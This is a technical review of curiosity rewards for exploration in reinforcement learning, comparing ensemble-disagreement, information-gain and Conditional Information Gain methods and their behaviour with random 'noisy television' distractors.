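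At λ = 0.1, every variance that enters the reward lies between 90% and 100% of the bound. This largely removes the problem with negative values, since the worst case for two members with equal means in 18 dimensions is now about −0.05 nats. But it also largely removes the discount for noise. Suppose the bound is 1, and the true noise variance is 0.01 in a quiet place and 1 in a noisy one. In both places, two members predict the noise correctly and their means are 0.2 apart. The next observation would help to settle which member is right in the quiet place, where the difference between the means is twice the standard deviation of the noise, but it would hardly help in the noisy place.

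| Variances used in the reward | Quiet place (nats) | Noisy place (nats) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As predicted (λ = 1) | 0.380 | 0.0050 | 76 |
| Moved towards the bound (λ = 0.1) | 0.0055 | 0.0050 | 1.1 |

With the rescaled variances, the two places give the agent almost the same reward. In its continuous experiments, MAX therefore mostly rewards the distance between the members' means. The reward for noise still fades eventually, but only because the means converge as the members see more data. The subtracted entropy, which distinguishes information gain from predictive entropy, contributes very little.

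### Rewarding the variance of the means

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta use this distance alone. Their members are deterministic networks that each predict a single next state, and the reward is the variance of these predictions across the ensemble:

r(s, a) = (1/M) Σᵢ ‖μᵢ(s, a) − μ̄(s, a)‖²

Here μᵢ is member i's prediction and μ̄ is the average over members. Pathak and colleagues train five members to minimise squared error, so the best prediction of a random outcome is its mean. With enough data, all members should learn that mean, and the variance between their predictions should go to zero, while each member's prediction error stays high.

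How closely this reward follows information gain depends on the noise. If the members' means are spread like a Gaussian with variance V, and each member assumes the same noise variance σ², then the overall prediction has a variance of V + σ² and the expected information gain in nats is

½ ln(1 + V/σ²)

When σ² is the same everywhere and the outcome is one-dimensional, this rises with V, so the two measures rank actions identically. Their rankings can differ in several other cases.

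Ensemble variance differs from expected information gain most importantly when some places are noisier than others. After n visits to a place with noise variance σ², the means predicted by members trained on resampled data have a variance of about σ²/n. The expected information gain about the mean from another visit is about 1/(2n), however noisy the place is, because σ² cancels. A reward equal to the ensemble variance remains proportional to σ². After 100 visits, it is 0.01 for a place with a noise variance of 1 and 1 for a television with a noise variance of 100. The television's reward does fade, as Pathak and colleagues argue, but it takes 10,000 visits to fall to 0.01, a hundred times as many as the quieter place, even though the expected information gain is about the same for both after equal numbers of visits.

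Outcomes with many dimensions cause a different distortion, because the variance reward adds up the variance in each dimension, while information gain grows only with its logarithm. Suppose the noise variance is 1. At one place, the members disagree in a single dimension with a variance of 100, which gives an information gain of 2.3 nats. At another, they disagree independently in ten dimensions with a variance of 5 in each, which gives 9.0 nats. The variance reward is 100 at the first place and 50 at the second, so it favours the first, where there is less to learn. Unlike information gain, the variance also depends on the units of measurement.

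Finally, the variance reward depends only on the members' predicted means. It would be zero for the two members that predicted the same mean with standard deviations of 1 and 10, although the expected information gain from an observation would be 0.43 nats.

Accepting these errors makes the reward very easy to compute. The reward also doesn't depend on the actual next state, so the agent can calculate how a small change in its action would change the reward, and use this gradient to adjust its policy directly instead of by trial and error. In a simulated test with a robot arm and a single object, Pathak and colleagues found that the arm learned to touch the object about ten times faster this way than with the same reward and the trial-and-error method REINFORCE.

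### Plan2Explore

*Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin et al., 2020) extended the variance reward to agents that plan from camera images. Its agent, Plan2Explore, has one large world model that compresses each image into a list of features and tracks the situation in a latent state. Five small networks use the latent state and the action to predict the next image's features, a list of 1,024 numbers. The reward is the variance of their predictions. The agent trains its exploration policy on sequences it imagines in the latent space, so it doesn't have to generate images to evaluate a plan.

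Sekar and colleagues also derive the reward from information gain. They treat the ensemble members as equally likely parameter settings and each member's prediction as a Gaussian with the same fixed variance. The average entropy of the members' predictions is then constant, so maximising information gain means maximising the entropy of the ensemble's overall prediction. That entropy has no convenient formula, but it is greatest when the members' means are far apart, so they use the variance of the means instead.

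The derivation is sound if the noise is constant. When the noise differs between states, how much one observation reveals about the mean depends on how noisy that observation is. Sekar and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that the fixed variance still applies in this case and will measure the information gained about the mean. The television with a noise variance of 100 shows what happens if the agent ignores the noise level.

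A later method, *CIG*, trains its ensemble the way Plan2Explore does but puts a noise variance back into the reward. Its ensemble members have no noise parameter either, so it estimates the variance afterwards from the gap between the observed transitions and the ensemble's average prediction. This estimate is accurate only if the average prediction is, since errors due to lack of training would also count as noise.

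Plan2Explore also saves compute by placing its ensemble on top of a single shared encoder, which turns images into features. It does not estimate uncertainty about the encoder. If the encoder maps an unfamiliar image to familiar features, all five networks receive familiar inputs and their predictions will probably agree.

### Results without distractors

MAX's discrete test was a chain of 50 states in which the agent starts next to the left end and moves one step left or right at a time, for 59 steps per episode. In about half of the states, chosen at random, the two actions have swapped effects, so always choosing "right" doesn't work. With an ensemble of three models, MAX had tried every transition after about 15 episodes, while two other exploration methods had tried only about 40% of them after 60 episodes. One gave a bonus for each new transition, using a perfect record of which were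 new. The other, Bootstrapped DQN, kept ten estimates of future reward and followed a different one in each episode.

Shyam and colleagues acknowledge that both rivals also try to collect task reward as they explore, whereas MAX only explores and plans with a learned model. The chain is deterministic as well. Their analysis found that members nearly always agreed on transitions they had trained on and disagreed on the rest, so the reward worked much like a marker for untried transitions. (A version with one random state slowed MAX down.)

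The continuous tests used simulated robots and ensembles of 32 members. They contained no distractor, but they weren't entirely free of noise, because Shyam and colleagues added a little Gaussian noise to the state. It was the same everywhere, so it gave the agent no reason to prefer one place to another. Four other agents took part:

- JDRX used MAX's reward but learned only from transitions it had experienced, without planning.
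- PERX used the ensemble's prediction error, also without planning.
- TVAX planned, but rewarded the variance between simulated trajectories, which includes the noise in each simulated step.
- A random policy served as the baseline.

In Ant Maze, a four-legged robot explores a U-shaped corridor. MAX reached the far end within 40 episodes, or 12,000 steps, by which time the agents that didn't plan were about halfway. In Half Cheetah, a two-legged running robot explores without a task, and the experimenters then use its world model to train policies for running and for flipping over. Data from a random policy were good enough for running, but flipping needed directed exploration, and the planning agents did better at it than the others.

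Both planning agents beat both reactive ones in Ant Maze and Half Cheetah. TVAX, which plans with a cruder reward, therefore did better than JDRX, which is reactive but uses the same reward as MAX. This suggests that planning mattered more than the exact choice of reward. MAX beat TVAX, which Shyam and colleagues attribute to its better reward and its way of sampling trajectories. Because the two agents differed in both, the result doesn't show how much the reward contributed. Wide coverage of the maze also didn't lead to success at tasks in it, because none of the methods learned a world model good enough for planning there.

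The results for the variance reward are also encouraging, but they too are confounded by other changes. In ordinary Atari games, which are nearly deterministic, Pathak and colleagues found that it usually did as well as or slightly better than prediction-error rewards. Rewarding the variance of the members' *errors* did much worse, since two members can be wrong by the same amount while predicting different things. They also trained a real robot arm to explore a table of objects. After 700 interactions, about 67% of its actions touched an object it had not seen in training, compared with 17% for a random policy and 1% for an agent with a prediction-error reward. But the prediction-error agent learned with REINFORCE, while the disagreement agent followed the gradient of its reward directly, so the gap can't be attributed to the reward alone.

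Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 simulated control tasks, with three random seeds. The agent received only images as input. It explored for 3.5 million steps without any task reward, and then had to solve each task using the world model it had learned. The scores below are averages over the tasks. In the second test, the agent explored for a million steps and then practised each of eight tasks for another 150,000 steps.

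| Agent | No practice, 20 tasks | Short practice, 8 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Plan2Explore | 564 | 644 |
| Prediction-error reward | 489 | 538 |
| Disagreement, planning one step ahead | – | 259 |
| MAX, adapted to images | – | 210 |
| Random exploration | 342 | 155 |
| Dreamer, which saw the task reward throughout | 695 | 700 |

Plan2Explore had the best average among the agents without task reward, but it came first in only 10 of the 20 tasks. The prediction-error agent won six and random exploration won four. In one of those four, turning an object with a simulated finger, random exploration scored 464 and Plan2Explore 271. The agent that planned only one step ahead scored low, which again suggests that much of the benefit comes from planning. MAX's score is weaker evidence, because Sekar and colleagues had to adapt it from low-dimensional states to images.

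### Ensemble size and cost

A small ensemble makes the estimate unreliable as well as limiting it to a low maximum. If the members' predictions in one dimension come from a Gaussian, the standard deviation of the estimated variance is 71% of the true variance with five members and 25% with 32. Averaging over many features reduces this scatter only to the extent that the members' errors in different features are independent.

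Large ensembles take a lot of compute. MAX used 32 networks, each with four hidden layers of 512 units, and retrained all of them from scratch after every 25 steps of exploration. Over the 20,000 steps of the Half Cheetah experiment, that comes to about 25,000 training runs.

*An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (Bucher, Schmeckpeper and colleagues, 2020) proposed a reward that needs only one world model. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish real transitions from predicted ones, and the agent chooses the actions whose predicted outcomes the discriminator scores as least realistic. In Ant Maze, with five random seeds, MAX covered more of the maze than the discriminator method when its ensemble had 16 or more members, but did significantly worse with smaller ensembles. Using a single model matters for robots that predict video, because one such model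 can take up a whole graphics processor, and an ensemble would then need one processor per member.

However, the discriminator does not estimate information gain. In these simulations, Bucher and colleagues used the mean of the predicted distribution as the prediction. For a screen of static, the mean is a uniform grey, which never looks like a real frame, so a good discriminator could keep rejecting it after the world model had learned everything about the static. The method therefore loses some of the protection against noise that was the main reason for measuring disagreement.

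Other methods get several predictions out of a single trained network. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units each time the network makes a prediction, and treats the results as an ensemble. The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around the trained weights, using the curvature of the training objective. *Active Exploration in Bayesian Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (Plou, Murillo and Martinez-Cantin, 2024) reports that both methods matched deep ensembles in simulated robot manipulation, with much less training time and memory. It adds that the single network can start from existing weights, whereas an ensemble needs fresh random ones. Pathak and colleagues had found dropout worse than an ensemble in Atari games with partly random actions, so how well dropout works may depend on the task.

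Plou and colleagues also replace the Jensen–Rényi form. They summarise all the sampled predictions with one Gaussian and use the log determinant of its covariance, leaving out the noise because they assume it is constant. The minus sign in their printed formula is presumably a mistake, since it would reward certainty. This measure handles many dimensions better than a plain sum of variances. But the determinant is zero when the number of samples is no greater than the number of state dimensions, so a small ensemble would need an extra term to keep the logarithm finite.

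### Gaussian processes and deep kernels

A Gaussian process doesn't need a diverse ensemble, because its posterior has an exact formula when the noise is Gaussian. With common kernels, its uncertainty returns to the prior level far from any data. An ensemble's uncertainty can be too low there if its networks happen to extrapolate alike. The expected information gain for a one-dimensional outcome is ½ ln(1 + V/σ²), where V is now the exact posterior variance of the function at that input.

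Training a Gaussian process is computationally demanding because it requires inverting a matrix with one row per transition, which takes time proportional to n³ for n transitions. The agent also needs a separate Gaussian process for each dimension of the next state, and another if it predicts the reward. Sparse approximations summarise the data with m representative points, so the inversion takes time proportional to m³ instead. For 20,000 transitions and 500 points, this is 64,000 times less computation, but the posterior is no longer exact.

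As a compromise, deep kernels use a neural network to compress the state and action into a few features, then apply a Gaussian process to those features. Comparing inputs with many dimensions then takes less computation, and the network can learn which differences between inputs matter. As with Plan2Explore's encoder, the uncertainty covers only what happens after the compression.

Caron and colleagues compared deep ensembles, Gaussian processes and deep kernels inside the same planning agent, using sparse approximations for the last two. The test was again a chain of 50 states, with a third action for staying put. The Gaussian processes and deep kernels explored only marginally better than the deep ensemble, so they concluded that an ensemble's approximate posterior is reliable enough to guide exploration. An ordinary learner with VIME's reward did worse than all three, but it also lacked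 a planner.

The chain is an easy case for an ensemble because it has only 150 state-action pairs, and the agent mainly has to recognise which ones it hasn't tried. Similar results on the chain don't show that an ensemble would match a Gaussian process in judging how much the agent can still learn from a noisy place it has visited many times. The overfitted pair of members got that judgement wrong.

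## Information over a whole sequence of actions

The rewards described so far score each transition separately, using the agent's beliefs at the time. An agent that plans ahead adds up the scores of its planned steps. But what the agent learns from one step changes how much it can learn from the next, so the sum can be wrong even if every score is right. For the coin of unknown bias, the first flip has an expected information gain of 0.28 bits, and the second adds 0.20 bits on average. The expected gain from both flips is therefore 0.48 bits, but an agent that scores both with its current belief expects 0.56.

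### When information gains add up

Sun, Gomez and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Planning to Be Surprised*, worked out how an agent should plan if it wants to learn as much as possible over its whole life. Let h be the agent's history so far, h′ a longer history that begins with h, and h″ a longer one still. The gain between two histories is the KL divergence of the later posterior from the earlier one. If p, p′ and p″ are the agent's posteriors after these three histories, the logarithm inside the divergence splits into two parts:

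log (p″/p) = log (p″/p′) + log (p′/p)

Seen from h′, the agent's possible later posteriors average out to the posterior it holds at h′. Averaging over everything that might follow h′ therefore turns the last term into the gain already made between h and h′:

E[gain(h → h″)] = gain(h → h′) + E[gain(h′ → h″)]

Information gain is thus additive in expectation, but not for the outcomes that actually occur, as the lever with two hypotheses shows. The agent starts out 90% sure of hypothesis A. If the door opens on the first pull, the agent considers both hypotheses equally likely, and the realised gain is 0.737 bits. If the door then stays shut on the second pull, the agent is again exactly 90% sure of A, and the realised gain is 0.531 bits. The two gains add up to 1.27 bits, although the agent's belief has not changed overall.

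Sun and colleagues found the same discrepancy in a simulation with 1,000 samples from a distribution over three outcomes. The running total of one-step gains could only rise, while the divergence of the current belief from the original one went up and down. They conclude that information gain works as an ordinary additive reward only for an agent that plans ahead. Houthooft and colleagues describe adding up one-step gains as a common way to approximate planning for maximal information. But VIME rewards gains after they occur, so it would reward both changes in the agent's belief about the lever.

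In terms of mutual information, additivity is the chain rule. If the agent has data D and intends to follow a certain sequence of actions, the information it expects from the next T states is

I(θ; s₁, …, s_T | D) = Σ_t I(θ; s_t | s₁, …, s_{t−1}, D)

Each term on the right uses the belief the agent would hold after the earlier steps of the plan. A planner that scores every step with its current belief computes Σ_t I(θ; s_t | D) instead, which can differ from the gain of the whole sequence. *Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference* (2026) uses the term "exploration redundancy" for the corresponding difference in a team of robots, which is the sum of the robots' separate gains minus the gain of the whole team. If the observations are independent once θ is known, this difference equals the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy, so it is never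 negative. Under this condition, scoring a fixed list of experiments one by one can overstate their joint information gain but never understate it.

### Planning with beliefs that change

Sun and colleagues use additivity to define a curiosity value, the information the agent expects from its next τ actions if it begins with action a and chooses well afterwards:

q_τ(h, a) = g(a | h) + Σ_o p(o | h, a) max_a′ q_{τ−1}(hao, a′)

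Here g(a | h) is the expected information gain of a alone, o is a possible observation, and hao is the history h followed by a and o. The formula looks like the standard one for the value of an action in reinforcement learning, except that the agent's belief changes over the course of the plan. Sun and colleagues prove that an agent maximises its expected total information gain if it always takes the action with the highest curiosity value, calculated over its remaining lifetime.

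A plan that branches on what the agent observes can do better than any fixed sequence of actions. Suppose an agent has two moves, and on each it can either pull the lever or use a separate device that is worth 0.15 bits the first time and nothing after that. The first pull is worth 0.211 bits and a second is worth 0.120 on average, so the best fixed sequence is one pull and one use of the device, for 0.361 bits. But the second pull is worth 0.531 bits if the door opened on the first, and only 0.030 if it stayed shut. The best plan is to pull the lever, then pull again if the door opens and use the device if it doesn't, which is worth 0.430 bits.

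Exact planning takes a lot of computation, because each step multiplies the number of branches by the number of actions and the number of possible observations. Even with two of each, planning 15 steps ahead means considering about a billion branches. The plan also has no natural end in a world with unpredictable outcomes, since the total information from a coin of unknown bias grows without limit. Sun and colleagues therefore add a discount factor γ, which they interpret as the probability that the agent can stay in the environment for another step. Discounting still fails in an artificial world they construct, where the supply of ever more complicated slot machines grows too quickly.

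In environments with a limited number of states and actions, the agent can plan approximately. It counts how often each next state has followed each state-action pair. Its belief about each pair is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution used for the coin to more than two outcomes. The expected information gain then has an exact formula. Before every move, the agent treats its current beliefs as fixed for the rest of the plan. This makes planning an ordinary problem that dynamic programming can solve in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. After the move, the agent updates its counts and plans again.

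The error from fixing the beliefs is at most K/c², where c is the smallest total count for any state-action pair (including the counts that represent the prior) and K depends only on the number of states and the discount factor. The gains shrink only in proportion to 1/c, so if every state can be reached from every other, the ratio of the approximate values to the exact ones converges to 1 as data accumulate.

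The guarantee is weakest at the start, when exploration matters most. As long as any pair remains untried, c stays at its prior value and the bound doesn't tighten. Treating beliefs as fixed is accurate once the agent has little left to learn. For the coin of unknown bias, the second flip is worth about 30% less than the first, but after 198 flips the next two differ in value by only about half a percent.

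The method also needs a separate count for every combination of state, action and next state. Storck and colleagues' world of 100 states and 100 actions would already need a million counts, and nothing the agent learned about one state-action pair would carry over to another. Shyam and colleagues point out that the 2011 experiments were limited to small tabular problems.

### Planning inside the learned model

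MAX, the agent built by Shyam and colleagues, extends planned exploration to neural networks. It plans in an imagined exploration problem that has the same states and actions as the real environment and starts from the agent's current state. For each imagined transition, MAX picks a random member of its ensemble and draws the next state from that member's prediction. The reward is the ensemble's disagreement about the transition. An ordinary planner or reinforcement-learning algorithm can then find a policy for the imagined problem, and the agent uses that policy in the real environment.

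In the chain of 50 states, MAX searched a tree of imagined futures before each move. For the simulated robots, it trained a new policy every 25 steps, first on stored experience and then on imagined episodes of 50 steps. The reactive agent JDRX did not train on imagined episodes. It could recalculate how informative its past transitions still were, which made it less prone to return to places that were no longer novel. But it could not evaluate a route it had never taken, which an active agent can do if its world model predicts the route well enough.

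MAX doesn't update its ensemble on imagined transitions, so, like the dynamic-programming method of 2011, it doesn't account for how observing some transitions would change the value of others. Shyam and colleagues acknowledge this simplification in their derivation. In the chain, it led the agent to plan loops between pairs of uncertain states instead of visits to many different ones.

For example, suppose switches A and B are next to each other, and getting to switch C takes one extra move. Each switch is wired in one of two equally likely ways, and a single try reveals which. The agent has four moves. The table compares two plans, first for the switches and then with each switch replaced by a coin of unknown bias.

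| Plan | Switches: sum of one-step scores (bits) | Switches: true expected gain (bits) | Coins: sum of one-step scores (bits) | Coins: true expected gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, A, B | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| A, B, walk, C | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

With the switches, the sum of one-step scores is higher for the loop because it counts each discovery twice, although the other plan would teach the agent more. With the coins, the loop is better because a second flip of the same coin is still fairly informative, so the agent learns more from it than from using the move to walk. A rule that penalised repetition would get the coin case wrong, whereas the chain rule gives the right answer in both cases.

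Replanning reduces this problem. In the chain, MAX retrained its models after every real transition, so once it had tried A and B it would have no reason to complete the loop. But replanning comes too late to correct a choice that the agent can't undo. Suppose the agent must enter one of two rooms, and the door locks behind it. The left room has two untried switches and the right room has six. If the agent then has six moves, looping between the two switches on the left scores 6 bits, the same as trying all six on the right. The agent may therefore choose the left room and learn only 2 bits.

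Double counting also affects teams of robots that share a belief, since several of them may plan to investigate the same thing. In the 2026 paper on multi-robot exploration, the robots commit to their plans one after another, and each robot scores its own plan as if it already had the evidence expected from the earlier plans. The sum of these corrected gains equals the team's joint gain. If the robots can calculate the gains exactly, the team achieves at least half the joint gain of the best possible combination of plans.

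### Conditional Information Gain

Applying the chain rule to a neural network requires a posterior over its weights for every imagined step. *Exploration via Planning for Information about the Optimal Trajectory* (Mehta, Char and colleagues, 2022) avoided this by using Gaussian processes, which restricted the method to states with few dimensions. *CIG* (Tim Joseph and colleagues) approximates the chain rule with the ensemble that Plan2Explore uses, and the resulting reward is called Conditional Information Gain.

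The agent imagines a sequence of T steps in the latent space of its world model, where each state is a list of d numbers. As in Sekar and colleagues' derivation of the Plan2Explore reward, the M ensemble members are equally likely and predict Gaussians with the same noise variance σ² in every dimension. Maximising information gain therefore still means maximising the entropy of the ensemble's overall prediction, now for the whole sequence.

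To get a formula for this entropy, Joseph and colleagues replace the mixture of M Gaussians with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance Σ. A Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given covariance, so this gives an upper bound:

H(s₁, …, s_T) ≤ ½ log det(2πe Σ), where Σ = C + σ²I

C is the covariance due to disagreement between members, and I is the identity matrix. With 15 steps and 200 dimensions, C has 3,000 rows and columns. The determinant measures the volume over which the predictions spread, so a plan scores well if the members disagree in many independent directions.

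Each ensemble member contributes its deviation from the ensemble mean to C. These deviations add up to zero, so C has at most M − 1 independent directions, or four for an ensemble of five. The information about which of the five members is right is still capped at 2.3 bits, but the cap now applies to the whole plan rather than to a single step. One observation with hundreds of dimensions may reveal which member is right, leaving almost no reward for the rest of the plan.

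Joseph and colleagues get around this limit with what they call trace reduction. For each pair of steps j and t, C contains a block of d × d numbers, which they replace with its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. The result is a matrix K with only one row and one column per step:

K_jt = (1/M) Σ_k δ_k(j) · δ_k(t)

Here δ_k(t) is the difference between member k's prediction for step t and the ensemble mean. The diagonal entry K_tt is the total disagreement at step t, which is Plan2Explore's reward up to a constant factor. The entry K_jt is large if the members deviate in similar ways at both steps. The number of independent directions is now limited by the smaller of T and (M − 1)d. With five members and at least 200 dimensions, (M − 1)d is at least 800, so all 15 steps can contribute a direction of their own. The score for the whole plan is

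J = log det(K + σ²d I)

After the trace reduction, the score is no longer a bound on information gain, because replacing the blocks can raise or lower the determinant, depending on the correlations they contained. If every block is a multiple of the identity matrix, the new score ranks plans as the Gaussian bound does. In general, the score keeps only two useful properties. More disagreement never lowers it, and extra disagreement brings diminishing returns.

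The reduction can also miss redundancy. Suppose the members disagree only about the weight of a cube, which affects one feature of the latent state at the first step and a different feature at the next. Observing the first step would reveal the weight and resolve the disagreement at both steps. But the members' deviations at the two steps are orthogonal, so K₁₂ is zero and the agent receives the full reward for both. Joseph and colleagues accept this limitation because five members are far too few to reliably estimate the correlations between hundreds of dimensions.

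### The reward for each step

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each step rather than one score per plan. A Cholesky factorisation writes the matrix K + σ²d I as LLᵀ, where L has zeros above its diagonal. The log determinant is then the sum of 2 log L_tt over all steps, so each step gets one of these terms as its reward:

r_t = log(K_tt + σ²d − kᵀ(K_< + σ²d I)⁻¹k)

The vector k contains the entries of K that link step t to the earlier steps, and K_< is the part of K for the earlier steps alone. The reward for step t is the logarithm of the sum of a noise floor and the part of the step's disagreement that the earlier steps do not explain. The rewards add up exactly to J, and each depends only on the current and earlier steps.

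In this example, two steps each have a disagreement of 9, and the noise floor σ²d is 1. The reward for the first step is ln 10, or 2.30. The table shows how the reward for the second step depends on how much of its disagreement is shared with the first.

| Overlap between the steps | K₁₂ | Part explained by the first step | Reward for the second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 2.30 |
| Partial | 6 | 3.6 | 1.86 |
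| Complete | 9 | 8.1 | 0.64 |

Plan2Explore would give both steps the same reward in all three cases. For a third step identical to the other two, the new reward would be 0.39, still above the minimum of 0, because noisy observations leave some uncertainty for the next one to reduce. In one dimension, where the trace reduction has no effect, these rewards are exactly twice the chain-rule terms, in nats, for an agent with a Gaussian belief of variance 9 and a noise variance of 1.

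The reward does not reproduce the full 2011 planning method. With Gaussian beliefs and known noise, the remaining uncertainty depends on where the agent has looked, not on what it saw, so the correction can't lead the agent to pull the lever again only if the door opens. The correction also covers only the 15 steps of one imagined sequence. If the agent imagines another sequence before retraining its ensemble, it can receive the full reward again for the same gap in its knowledge.

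The extra computation is small for short plans. Joseph and colleagues report less than 1% more arithmetic than for Plan2Explore, though training took about 10% longer. The computation needed for the factorisation grows with the cube of the number of steps, so they warn that it may be impractical for learners that need rewards over real episodes of hundreds of steps.

### Results without distractors

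Joseph and colleagues compared seven curiosity rewards in the same image-based agent, DreamerV2, with five random seeds per task. The agents never saw a task reward. Besides Plan2Explore, random network distillation and the prediction-error reward on inverse-dynamics features, the comparison included three other methods:

- APT rewards states that are far from their nearest neighbours among other imagined states.
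- E3B rewards states unlike those earlier in the same episode.
- E3B × P2E multiplies E3B's reward by Plan2Explore's.

Seven of the twelve tasks had no distractor. Three of these were grid worlds, where the measure was how many episodes happened to end in success. In the other four, it was the share of places, configurations or sub-tasks the agent had reached.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Result for Conditional Information Gain |
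|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | Pass through seven rooms with closed doors | About ten times as many successes as Plan2Explore |
| KeyCorridor | Fetch a key, then an object behind a locked door | Level with APT; Plan2Explore behind, but with overlapping intervals by the end |
| ObstructedMaze | Find hidden keys and move balls that block doors | About half as many successes as APT |
| AntMaze | Walk a four-legged robot through a maze | Reached full coverage first, closely followed by E3B × P2E |
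| Cube-Triple | Rearrange three cubes with a robot arm | Largest lead of the four robot tasks; Plan2Explore second |
| Puzzle 3×3 | Press buttons that also switch their neighbours | Level with APT and the prediction-error reward |
| Scene | Operate buttons, a drawer, a window and a block | Reached full coverage later than Plan2Explore and random network distillation |

The reward had its largest advantage over Plan2Explore on robot tasks where consecutive steps often involve the same uncertainty, as expected from the double-counting argument. In AntMaze, for example, many steps in a row depend on the same unknown details of how the agent's legs move. In Scene, most methods quickly covered the small set of possibilities, so better planning could add little.

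The new reward loses most clearly on ObstructedMaze. Joseph and colleagues suggest that spreading visits evenly works well there because the objects the agent needs are scattered around the maze. They also claim that their method is the only one in the top tier on every task, which is hard to reconcile with APT's twofold lead. The new reward clearly leads in their aggregate scores, but those scores include the five tasks with distractors, so they don't show whether it leads in clean environments.

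In the grid worlds, more varied visits did not reliably lead to more success. APT and E3B usually spread their visits most evenly within an episode, but E3B was among the least successful methods on every task. The new reward produced only slightly more varied visits than Plan2Explore, so its advantage over that method seems to come mainly from which places the agent visits.

The comparison with Plan2Explore alone can't show that correcting for redundancy is what helps, because the new reward also adds a noise floor and takes a logarithm. The logarithm gives less weight to a single very uncertain step and more to several moderately uncertain ones. Joseph and colleagues therefore removed parts of the reward in AntMaze:

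- Without the trace reduction, coverage stopped growing early in training and never recovered.
- Without the correction for earlier steps, the agent still learned steadily but more slowly. The confidence intervals were separate from those of the full method until the middle of training.
- Without the noise floor as well, the results were indistinguishable from those of the version that lacked only the correction.

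This is good evidence that the correction speeds up exploration in AntMaze, since the versions without it kept the logarithm. Joseph and colleagues report no such test for MultiRoom, so we don't know how much of the tenfold lead there comes from the correction.

Late in the AntMaze runs, earlier steps explained 10–25% of the disagreement at the most uncertain steps and almost none at familiar ones. This was far less than the 90% in the example of two identical steps, but enough to change which steps the agent preferred. Ranking a plan's steps by the reward gave almost the same order as ranking them by plain disagreement in familiar territory, but in plans that reached uncertain places, the two rankings often agreed only weakly and were occasionally reversed.

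## What happens in tests with random distractors

When outcomes are pure noise, ensemble disagreement should fade as the members learn the average outcome, but we can't tell from the theory whether it fades soon enough to keep an agent from wasting time on the noise. Several groups have tested this by adding randomness to environments that their agents could otherwise explore. The noise usually disrupted ensemble-based rewards less than rewards for prediction error or novelty, but it could still disrupt them.

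### A random state next to the start

Shyam and colleagues tested their agent MAX after making one state in the 50-state chain random. In the leftmost state, next to where the agent starts, each action had an equal chance of leaving the agent in place or moving it one step to the right. Over five runs with an ensemble of three networks, MAX still explored the chain, but more slowly than in the original version.

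The only comparison was with MAX in the ordinary chain. Shyam and colleagues didn't test an agent rewarded for prediction error, but they argue that it would keep returning to the trap because the trap is much easier to reach than a distant unexplored state.

They attribute the slowdown to the networks having trained on different outcomes for the same input, which made them disagree about the trap. This doesn't quite fit their setup, in which all three networks learned from the same data and differed only in their random initial weights. The networks may still have disagreed because training had not brought them to the same probabilities. If they put the chance of staying in the trap at 40%, 50% and 60%, their disagreement would be only 0.019 bits, while an untried transition can score up to 1.58 bits. But MAX does not update its ensemble on imagined transitions, so a plan that visited the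 trap 50 times would score 0.019 bits each time, or almost a full bit in total.

MAX's continuous tests had a little Gaussian noise in every state. Shyam and colleagues blame this noise for the poor results of the agent rewarded for prediction error, but they report no run without the noise. The reactive agent that used MAX's reward also fell behind the planning agents, so a lack of planning probably explains part of the gap.

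### Noise that depends on speed and position

Caron and colleagues made two noisy versions of Mountain Car, the task in which a car must build up speed to get out of a valley. In one version, the noise in the next state has the same variance everywhere. In the other, the variance is larger at high speeds and near the bottom of the valley. They used a deep ensemble as the world model in both.

In the first experiment, the car acted at random while Caron and colleagues recorded three possible rewards every 64 steps. The estimate of expected information gain fell towards zero at a similar rate in both versions, as it should. Prediction error and predictive entropy levelled off at higher values, and the entropy stayed higher where the noise varied. But a car acting at random doesn't seek out noise, so this experiment can't show what an agent would do if it followed the reward.

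In the second experiment, the agent did follow the reward. It planned up to 100 steps ahead, using ten imagined trajectories, and had 1,000 real steps to reach the goal. The table shows how many of 20 runs succeeded.

| Curiosity reward | Constant noise | Varying noise |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 17 | 18 |
| Predictive entropy | 10 | 8 |

A random policy never reached the goal in 10,000 steps, although it visited about 90% of the state space. With constant noise, agents that received the same two curiosity rewards but didn't plan also failed in every run.

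The gap between the rewards is unlikely to be due to chance, especially with varying noise (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.04 with constant noise and 0.002 with varying noise). But most of the gap also appeared with constant noise, where predictive entropy should rank actions in the same order as expected information gain. The advantage grew from seven runs to ten when the noise varied, and three runs out of 20 are too few to attribute to how the reward handles noise.

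Something else must have held back the entropy agent. The ensemble may have estimated different noise levels in different places even when the true level was constant. The constant part of the entropy may also have discouraged the agent from reaching the goal, which ends the run. An agent that receives a positive curiosity reward at every step, even for things it knows well, gives up that reward by finishing.

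Mountain Car is also a fairly mild test of distraction, because an attraction to noise would partly help the agent. The agent would seek out the valley bottom, which the car has to leave, but also the high speeds the car needs to get out of the valley.

### Televisions with a remote control

The tests in *CIG* are closer to the original television problem, because the agent sets off the noise by its own actions and can do so as often as it likes. Joseph and colleagues added a distractor to five of their tasks:

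- In the grid worlds KeyCorridor and ObstructedMaze, the floor in view takes on new random colours whenever the agent uses the "drop" action. In MultiRoom, the same action changes the colour of an orb.
- In AntMaze, the maze walls change colour whenever one component of the action exceeds a threshold.
- In Puzzle 3×3, the robot arm changes colour whenever it presses the centre button.

The tests with random distractors compared the same seven curiosity rewards as the clean tasks, with five seeds each. Settings specific to each rival method stayed at their published defaults.

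In the three grid worlds, only Conditional Information Gain and Plan2Explore still succeeded regularly, and Conditional Information Gain did so more often. The other five rewards almost never succeeded, including APT, which had been the best method on the clean ObstructedMaze.

On the noisy ObstructedMaze, APT spread its visits over the grid cells more evenly than the other methods but rarely completed the chain of steps that the task required. The agent could carry the remote control and change the colours anywhere, so it kept moving rather than standing in front of a screen.

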